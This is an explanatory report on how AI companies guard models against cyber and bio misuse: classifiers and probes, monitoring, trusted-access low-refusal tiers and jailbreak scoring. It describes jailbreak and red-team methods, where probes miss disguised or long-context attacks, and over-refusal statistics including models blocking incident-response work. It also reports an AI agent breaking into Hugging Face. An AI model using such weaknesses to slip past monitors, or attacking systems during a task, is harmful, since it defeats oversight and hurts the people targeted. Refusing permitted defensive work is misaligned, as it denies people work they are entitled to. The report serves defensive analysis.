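# Detecting AI Misuse and Granting Trusted Access to Low-Refusal Models

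## What guards a deployed model, and what a capability test leaves out

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, which are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. These models can also carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Users reach a model through an app or an API (a connection for other software), and every request passes through systems the company controls. The company can therefore try to stop people from using its model for serious harm, especially cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

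Much of what AI companies would like to stop is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Someone who looks for flaws in a web browser may want to fix them or to break into other people's computers, and the work looks much the same until the last step. Companies have responded by putting protections around the public versions of their models. They have also set up trusted-access programs, which give vetted users conditional access to a low-refusal model, one that carries out risky requests the public version declines or blocks.

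### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit for a known browser flaw, meaning code that uses the flaw to gain some control over the machine running the browser. Since the flaw is known, a fix probably exists, and the exploit will work only against people who have not installed it. A security worker might want the exploit to show a reluctant employer that the update is urgent, while a thief would want it to attack people who have not updated.

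The company checks the account before it sees the request, and that check mostly settles which version of the model will receive it. An ordinary subscriber gets the public model with its standard protections. A user who wants more must pass identity verification, which confirms who a person or organization is. Banks call this "know your customer". *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations for Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security workers.

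The model's own training is the next safeguard. Developers train a model to be helpful but also to decline some requests. A refusal is when the model declines a request because of that training. Persistent attempts can overcome this training, and a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests in which an automated attacker tried to get several Claude models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It completed most of the tasks against Claude Opus 4.6, which had trained refusals but no separate system for blocking cyber requests.

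The safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable 5 has a two-stage version for cyber requests. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by scanning the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Anything the probe flags as suspicious goes to a second language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the app tells the user about the switch. Through the API, a blocked request fails and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

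ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, closely resembles the browser request. The model receives a flawed build of V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, so the classifier was often reacting to a pattern of work rather than to the opening message.

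A classifier that catches this much will also wrongly flag or block some harmless requests and users, which are called false positives. Some of these are deliberate. Companies keep a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered any safeguard. That is an average over all users, including people who use the model for spreadsheets, and the share must be much higher for people who work in security.

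Whatever the classifier does, the provider can analyze stored traffic later to find patterns of misuse, which is called offline monitoring. This can catch a user who splits an exploit into twenty dull-looking questions, if the records still exist. For this reason, Anthropic required 30-day storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some business customers had previously had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

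If investigators find misuse, the company can ban the account. A ban is only a small nuisance to a user who can open another account the same afternoon, so this last layer of protection depends on the first, which is checking users' identities before giving them access.

Companies call this arrangement defense in depth, because each layer should catch some of what the others miss. It is now ordinary practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found safeguards on deployment in all twelve of the company policies it covered. All these safeguards depend on the model staying on servers the company controls. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, then run and alter them outside the provider's sight. A user can therefore train the refusals away and switch off any classifier, and the provider has no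 account to ban.

### What "low-refusal" covers

The term has long caused confusion. Anthropic used it for the versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 on which it ran its weapons tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, complained that it had no precise definition, so outsiders could not tell how often those versions refused. The term now covers at least three things.

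A provider can leave the public model unchanged and switch off the classifier. OpenAI did this for its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026 in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its program. A provider can also train a separate model to refuse less, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. For testing, developers use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

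Retraining a model to refuse less can have a far larger effect than switching off a classifier. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the classifier layer. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the protection against these requests therefore came from the model's trained refusals.

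Blue users still have a capable tool. On OpenAI's own run of ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns, even though it refused 98% of one set of attack requests in a different test. A refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses, and OpenAI chose that set to measure what the retraining had changed.

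A model can still refuse harmful requests when its deployment safeguards are off. Without them, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97% of the plainly harmful single requests in Anthropic's general test, which covered sixteen policy areas. Because a refusal during a capability test looks just like an inability, Anthropic used a helpful-only version for much of its biology testing. Even that version considered refusing on a small fraction of tasks, according to Anthropic, which thinks this affected its conclusions only slightly.

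### Why a capability assessment does not settle the matter

A capability assessment tests what a model can do, usually before release. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared rely on such tests to set thresholds of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. This is sensible because a model that cannot write exploits will not help an attacker much, however weak its safeguards. But the result does not show whether a release is safe, as Anthropic's release of June 9, 2026 clearly demonstrates.

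On that day Anthropic launched one model under two names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the numbers set during training. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers covering areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic also planned a configuration for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards kept.

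Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, on flaws in Firefox 147. Each trial started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, and the model had to turn one of them into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable 5 blocks, did so in 22 (8.8%). When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers blocking responses outright and nobody trying to evade them, the model made no progress. The system card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The stated reason is that the classifiers fired consistently on the tests and that, with blocked requests handed to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 performed almost identically to that model.

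The two figures represent the danger from different users. The lower one applies to a member of the public who asks and accepts a refusal. The higher one is closer to the capability available to a Glasswing partner, a thief who steals the weights, or someone with a jailbreak that works on long tasks. It is still not the chance of breaking into a real browser, because the test left out Firefox's process sandbox, which an attacker would also have to get past. How far a determined outsider can get from the lower figure toward the higher one depends on the safeguards, and a test with the safeguards off cannot measure that. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single offensive cyber questions within a few hours. About two days later they had some multi-step attacks partly working, though they could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

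In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which built Firefox exploits in 70.8% of trials, because of the jump in capability. Two months later it released a slightly more capable model to the public, saying that its safeguards had improved and were now strong enough. That judgment may be wrong, but capability scores can't be used to check it, since the higher scores alone would be a reason against release.

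Formal thresholds did not determine Anthropic's decision either. The company blocked offensive use of Mythos 5 by the public even though it had placed the model in the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its compliance framework. That tier is for models that still depend on human input to complete large-scale operations.

The same weights can be low-risk or high-risk depending on who can reach them, what the provider blocks and what it notices. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and that it also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. OpenAI was announcing wider access when it published this, so the argument suits its commercial interests. The argument is equally useful to the company's critics, because a model becomes more dangerous if vetting is careless or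 nobody looks at the logs, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

Capability tests also don't measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools allow. A high-scoring model provides little uplift if a free tool does the same job, but someone who could previously do nothing can gain a great deal from a model with a middling score.

### Tests before and after safeguards

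Capability tests leave out a model's safeguards, so the obvious remedy is to test the model both without them and with them. Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI call these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" tests. The pre-mitigation test uses a model that refuses nothing, and estimates the harm someone could do after getting round every protection. The post-mitigation test uses the model as released to users, and estimates the harm someone could do without bypassing the safeguards. Together, the two results give four cases, and the researchers draw a different conclusion about release from each.

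| | Refuses dangerous requests consistently | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capabilities found** | Possibly safe through a restricted API, if the weights stay secure | Unfit for any deployment until the safeguards improve |

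*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial of two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o. Both showed similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry, answering 70 to 75% of test questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would have missed this difference. The trial was only an illustration, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. They also chose their cut-off points arbitrarily.

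The second test also misleads without the first. A model that fails to do something harmful may be unwilling or merely unable, and if it is merely unable, its successor may be both able and willing. Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 on automated influence campaigns. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill. For the test of Fable 5 with the rewinding attacker, the company chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would be evidence that the safeguards had worked. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

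Both kinds of test give lower bounds. Better prompting may bring out abilities that the first test missed, and a new jailbreak may defeat safeguards that passed the second. The second result also goes out of date sooner, because providers keep adjusting the safeguards. Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, and their *System Card* (2026) described one such adjustment. The public model would now look for flaws in source code for any user, but the classifier still blocked the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. Meanwhile, the Firefox score without safeguards had risen to 98.0%.

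The four-way scheme also doesn't account for who is using the model. Mythos 5, as provided to a Glasswing partner, has dangerous capabilities and weak refusal in cybersecurity, a combination for which Bowen and colleagues would allow no deployment. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted by METR, lets the company share a model with reduced safeguards with trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, provide equivalent assurance.

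### Four views on who should get what

One view is that providers should block dangerous requests from everyone, including professionals, because a request for an exploit reads the same whoever sends it, and a criminal can steal or fake a credential. Blocking these requests hinders defenders, and how much depends on how much harmless work the classifiers also block.

OpenAI's programs take a second approach, verify and unlock, in which the provider checks who is asking, refuses fewer requests from verified users, and monitors what they do. OpenAI argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wants to use objective, increasingly automated checks to determine who qualifies. This approach works only if those checks are reliable. In practice, companies combine the two approaches, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos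 5 for its partners.

Others favor wide release, arguing that attackers will soon have comparable tools anyway, so restrictions mainly slow down defenders. This complaint has some basis, since Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. But the argument holds only if restrictions delay attackers briefly. If they delay attackers by a year, defenders can do a lot of patching in that time.

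The fourth view is that governments should decide, because a company that profits from a release should not be the sole judge of its risks. This has already happened once, with the June pair. Anthropic had to suspend access to both models soon after launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, export controls applied to Mythos 5, and the company restored that model to a set of US organizations after the government approved. An official making such a decision needs to know how well the safeguards and the vetting work, but a capability score, the easiest evidence to ask for, doesn't measure either.

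## The case for blocking dangerous requests from everyone

A provider that blocks a dangerous request from everyone never has to decide whom to believe. It sees an account and some text, and neither shows what the user plans to do with the answer. A stated purpose is weak evidence because the user can make it up. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, but introduced them with different purposes. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

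Legitimate and dangerous requests are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is supposed to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone building a weapon could describe their work in exactly the same words as an honest researcher on such a project.

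Checking a user's identity helps only if the name is real and the person using the account is the one the provider vetted. Criminals steal logins, and an employee of a respectable firm can still intend harm. Providers cannot always verify even simple facts about a user. When US export controls barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company suspended both for everyone, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

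Timing also favors a block. Monitoring may reveal an attacker a day later, and the provider can then close the account, but the attacker still has the exploit. Linder and colleagues add that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage. If that is right, the harm from one wrongly trusted user could outweigh the benefit from a great many correctly trusted ones, so a policy that makes exceptions has to get nearly all of them right. A block for everyone has no exceptions to get wrong and requires no identity checks.

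The argument assumes a machine that can recognize a dangerous request, leave harmless ones alone, and run cheaply enough to check every message.

### How a safety classifier decides

To build a classifier, a developer first writes rules describing which content is allowed and which is not. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. The developer uses the rules to generate many artificial conversations, both allowed and disallowed, and trains a model on them to estimate how likely a conversation is to be harmful. The developer then sets a threshold, and the system blocks conversations that score above it. For its cyber classifiers, Anthropic began with examples of harmful exchanges, added variants resembling the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks generated by automated red-teamers, which are programs that search for ways past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long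 tasks that a model carries out on its own, since these could enable abuse on a large scale.

Anthropic's first-generation system, published in 2025, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers exploited this separation, since either half of a conversation can look innocent without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing.

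To compare the two designs, Anthropic's researchers invited outsiders to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They called a method a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the older design, and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the older design.

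A two-stage cascade, like the one on Fable 5, reduces the computing needed to screen requests. The first classifier uses little computing time and can be set to flag requests liberally, because a false alarm only sends the request to a second, more compute-intensive classifier and doesn't itself cause a refusal. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier.

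The researchers then reduced the compute needed for the lightweight check even further by using a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies each activation number in the list *a* by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant: *z = w·a + b*. The higher *z* is, the more harmful the text appears. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so this sum is almost the only extra work. For one open-weight model, the researchers put it at about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed for a small separate classifier.

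Training a probe is difficult because each example conversation has a single label, but the probe has to score text as it arrives. A harmful conversation often opens harmlessly, and a naive training method would teach the probe to flag the opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also weighted each position in the training penalty by the exponential of that average, which concentrates the penalty where the probe most strongly indicates harm. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the conversation later turns harmful, while a strong false alarm adds a lot.

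In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score for those conversations is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design here = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
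|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system Anthropic described in 2025 had refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, so the gain in cost and convenience is large. The gain in security is harder to judge. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found only one high-risk vulnerability, but with so small a count, its lead over the two designs above it in the table could be luck. No one found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that worked on all eight questions. But nobody in the bounty program had found one for the two-classifier cascade either, and expert attackers outside the program later did, with a lot of effort and automated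 tools.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first tier checks whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI's second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the biology conversations.

### Why cyber requests are harder to sort

Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but many have one for asking how an intruder got into a database, and their questions resemble an intruder's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on this problem, using prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on the public version of Gemini.

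The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that superficially resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge each prompt, which costs over 10,000 times as much. Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions.

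A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower overall error, though the margins of error overlap widely. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods did much against attackers who adapt to the defense.

A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, because the harmful tokens had little effect on an average that included hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The selected probe instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, and it missed 3% of these attacks.

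Because attacks are rare, even an error rate of 0.7% can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack and the rest resemble the ordinary coding prompts in Google's test. Out of a million requests, the probe would catch about 910 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold with this in mind, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A company that feared attacks more would give missed attacks more weight and annoy more customers with false alarms.

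### Rules about topics and rules about content

The simplest rule for a classifier is to block a whole topic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model, including questions about lab results and school biology. A topic rule is quick to write and hard to evade with a cover story, because the subject is still biology. But it also blocks a great deal of harmless work.

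Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its general subject and stated purpose. They use five measures. The first two are how much of an attack the answer would complete and how much harm that attack could do. The next two cover the value to defenders, which depends on how much the answer would improve someone's security and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. The fifth, technical complexity, matters for both attackers and defenders. An answer that takes little expertise adds little to what an attacker could find with a search engine, while an expert answer can help a defender who has no expert on staff.

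Their examples with a private codebase show how this differs from a topic rule. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws contributes a little, because the attacker would still have to exploit them. If the user also asks for exploits for the flaws it finds, the model is doing the main technical work. If it must then find exposed machines and run the exploits against them, it is doing nearly all the work. A topic rule would treat the last three requests alike because they are all about security flaws.

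The potential harm varies just as widely. Tightening access permissions on a company's cloud account carries almost no risk, but tampering with a hospital's backup power could kill people, even if the change is technically routine.

Linder and colleagues assess danger one answer at a time, because a few capable attackers can do most of the damage with the right piece of help, but they add up the defensive value over everyone who might ask. The threshold for blocking requests is not part of the framework and depends on how much risk a company will accept. The ratings come from expert judgment.

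Its designers also acknowledge that a system that judges each request separately will miss an attack split into many small ones. Blocking therefore needs some form of monitoring across requests, even when nobody gets special access.

### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published the rules behind Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which sort requests into four categories.

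| Category | An example | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a client's security test | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a public system exposes | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
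| Benign use | Studying logs after a break-in | Allow |

These rules depend mostly on content. They treat reverse-engineering malware as benign but prohibit improving it, although the topic is the same. Some prohibited activities have honest uses. Defenders regularly practice evading detection software, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with this because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

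Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find, and it sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix the rest. It is hard to tell how obscure a flaw is before anyone has found it, so in practice a classifier can only estimate this. The boundary should also move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Blocking everyone is hardest to defend in the high-risk category. Anthropic says that legitimate work differs from crime here in who is doing it and with what authorization. However well trained, a classifier can't tell from a piece of code whether a signed contract authorizes the work. Anthropic describes the block as a measure for the time being, which is a weaker position than saying that nobody should have this help.

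The safety margin is the large fraction of low-risk requests that the classifier blocks. Its scores for harmless and harmful requests overlap, so any threshold that catches nearly all the harmful ones will also catch some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users. The margin also provides a buffer against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless, and an attacker has to get much further past it to obtain something dangerous.

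Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin more bearable, since the weaker model's answer is often good enough. A user with a harmless request loses the difference in quality between the two models. Attackers can still get whatever help the weaker model will give, but Anthropic has already judged that model safe to offer.

### The price in blocked work

Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This is the mildest of the available figures, and it does not separate false alarms from real ones.

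The classifiers look worse on FrontierBench, a coding benchmark of 74 hard technical tasks, including physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls to the model, and that the flagged calls came from 26% of attempts. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls, from 4% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a classifier. The tasks represent ordinary technical work, so presumably nearly all of these flags were false positives. Some must have come from the biology classifier, which at that point still blocked most biology requests.

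The flags probably also affected the result. Fable 5 scored 33.7% on the benchmark, while Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic considers less capable overall, scored 44.4%. Whenever a classifier flagged something, the work went to Opus 4.8, which scores 18.7% when it does the whole benchmark alone.

Fallback can hide how much the classifiers block. The testing firm Vals AI, whose results appear in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ran Fable 5 with fallback switched on and got 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When it counted questions passed to an older model as failures, the score was 56%, so the older model had supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. Blocking seriously hampers people in a few fields while barely affecting most users.

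Stricter rules also affected benchmark scores. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a newly reported way around the safeguards. It blocked the method in over 99% of cases but, according to Anthropic, also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. After the change, Mercor measured Fable 5 at 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points below the model's June score. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed.

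Since then Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks several times, in different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Much of the difference comes from a looser rule that lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic could loosen the rule because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into exploits.

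Anthropic made its biology classifier better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The August update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

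Anthropic reported a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, released in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Because the new model was better at cyber tasks than Fable 5, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, and its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The drop in false positives despite the wider margin suggests that the classifiers had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But false positives seem unlikely to disappear, since each more capable model gives its developer a reason to widen the margin again.

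These figures are all relative. After an 85% cut in blocks, many or few harmless requests could still be blocked, depending on how many were blocked before.

### When someone gets past the classifier

The usual objection to blocking is that every classifier can be jailbroken, so blocking stops honest users but not criminals. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) made this point in its title. Anthropic agrees that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, but defends blocking on the grounds that jailbreaks differ enormously in what they yield.

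Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or an ambiguous one just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. On June 30 the company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then appeared minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

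Its main example is the report by Amazon researchers that led to the export controls. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model. If Anthropic's results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

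In another public demonstration, the question was which safeguard had failed. A researcher posted a claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. This does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately from the model.

Anthropic is judging its own product in both cases, but some outside evidence points the same way. An external bug bounty, which pays people to report jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of them. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief initial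 round of testing. Public reports also come from people willing to publish, and someone with a universal jailbreak and criminal plans would keep quiet about it.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on the GPQA Diamond questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore be working with a much weaker model. However, the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy very little.

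### Scoring a jailbreak

Calling a jailbreak "minor" is not much use to a government official if every company defines the word for itself. Anthropic has been working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
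- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on. A method that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A published method gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

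The sum of the scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the method is.

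Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool or model can. The capability gain is substantial, so the other axes count too. If the jailbreak method finds only this flaw and the method's discoverer keeps it confidential, it scores 0 for both breadth and discoverability, which limits the total score. Reviewers could still raise the level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

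If someone jailbroke a present-day model and it found the same flaw, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The score differs from the first case only because other tools can now find the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

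Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of total danger because the score falls whenever another company releases a model that can do the same thing. Log4Shell also makes this measure look better than it is, since defenders have had years to patch it. A jailbreak that helped find a new flaw would score just as low on capability gain if several public models could find the same flaw today, even though nobody would have patched it yet.

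## The case for verifying users and refusing them less

Supporters of trusted access argue that providers should check users' identity and authorization outside the conversation, then refuse verified users less. The text of a security request often fits a defender and an attacker equally well, so a provider that skips these checks has to refuse defenders along with attackers. A determined attacker who is refused will look for another tool.

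Current safeguards sort security requests badly. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built on vulnerable software. Each task asked for an analysis of a flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. The study classed analysis as safe, exploits as risky, and proofs of concept as either, depending on how much work they left for an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance between refusing risky requests and allowing safe ones, but it still scored slightly below a crude rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else.

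Telling the model about a legitimate purpose helped little. When Saebo and colleagues introduced requests with, for example, a claim to be testing a client's systems, three of the five models they tried barely changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 refused more of the safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra let more of the risky ones through.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) had found something similar in models from 2024, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 21.8% of those in which the student claimed to be authorized. When the researchers deleted these claims, the models refused 13.7% of the same tasks. The models were arguably right to be suspicious of the claims, so proof of authorization has to reach the provider by some route other than the prompt.

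The best-known case of model safeguards hurting a defender is from July 2026. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident.

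The case supports the argument less clearly than it seems to. Anthropic's own rules class incident response as benign, so a more accurate classifier might have allowed this work without any vetting. Hugging Face also finished the analysis in hours, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, running with reduced cyber refusals during an internal test, rather than from a criminal with a better tool. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, though access would have been more useful a week earlier.

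### From structured access to tiers

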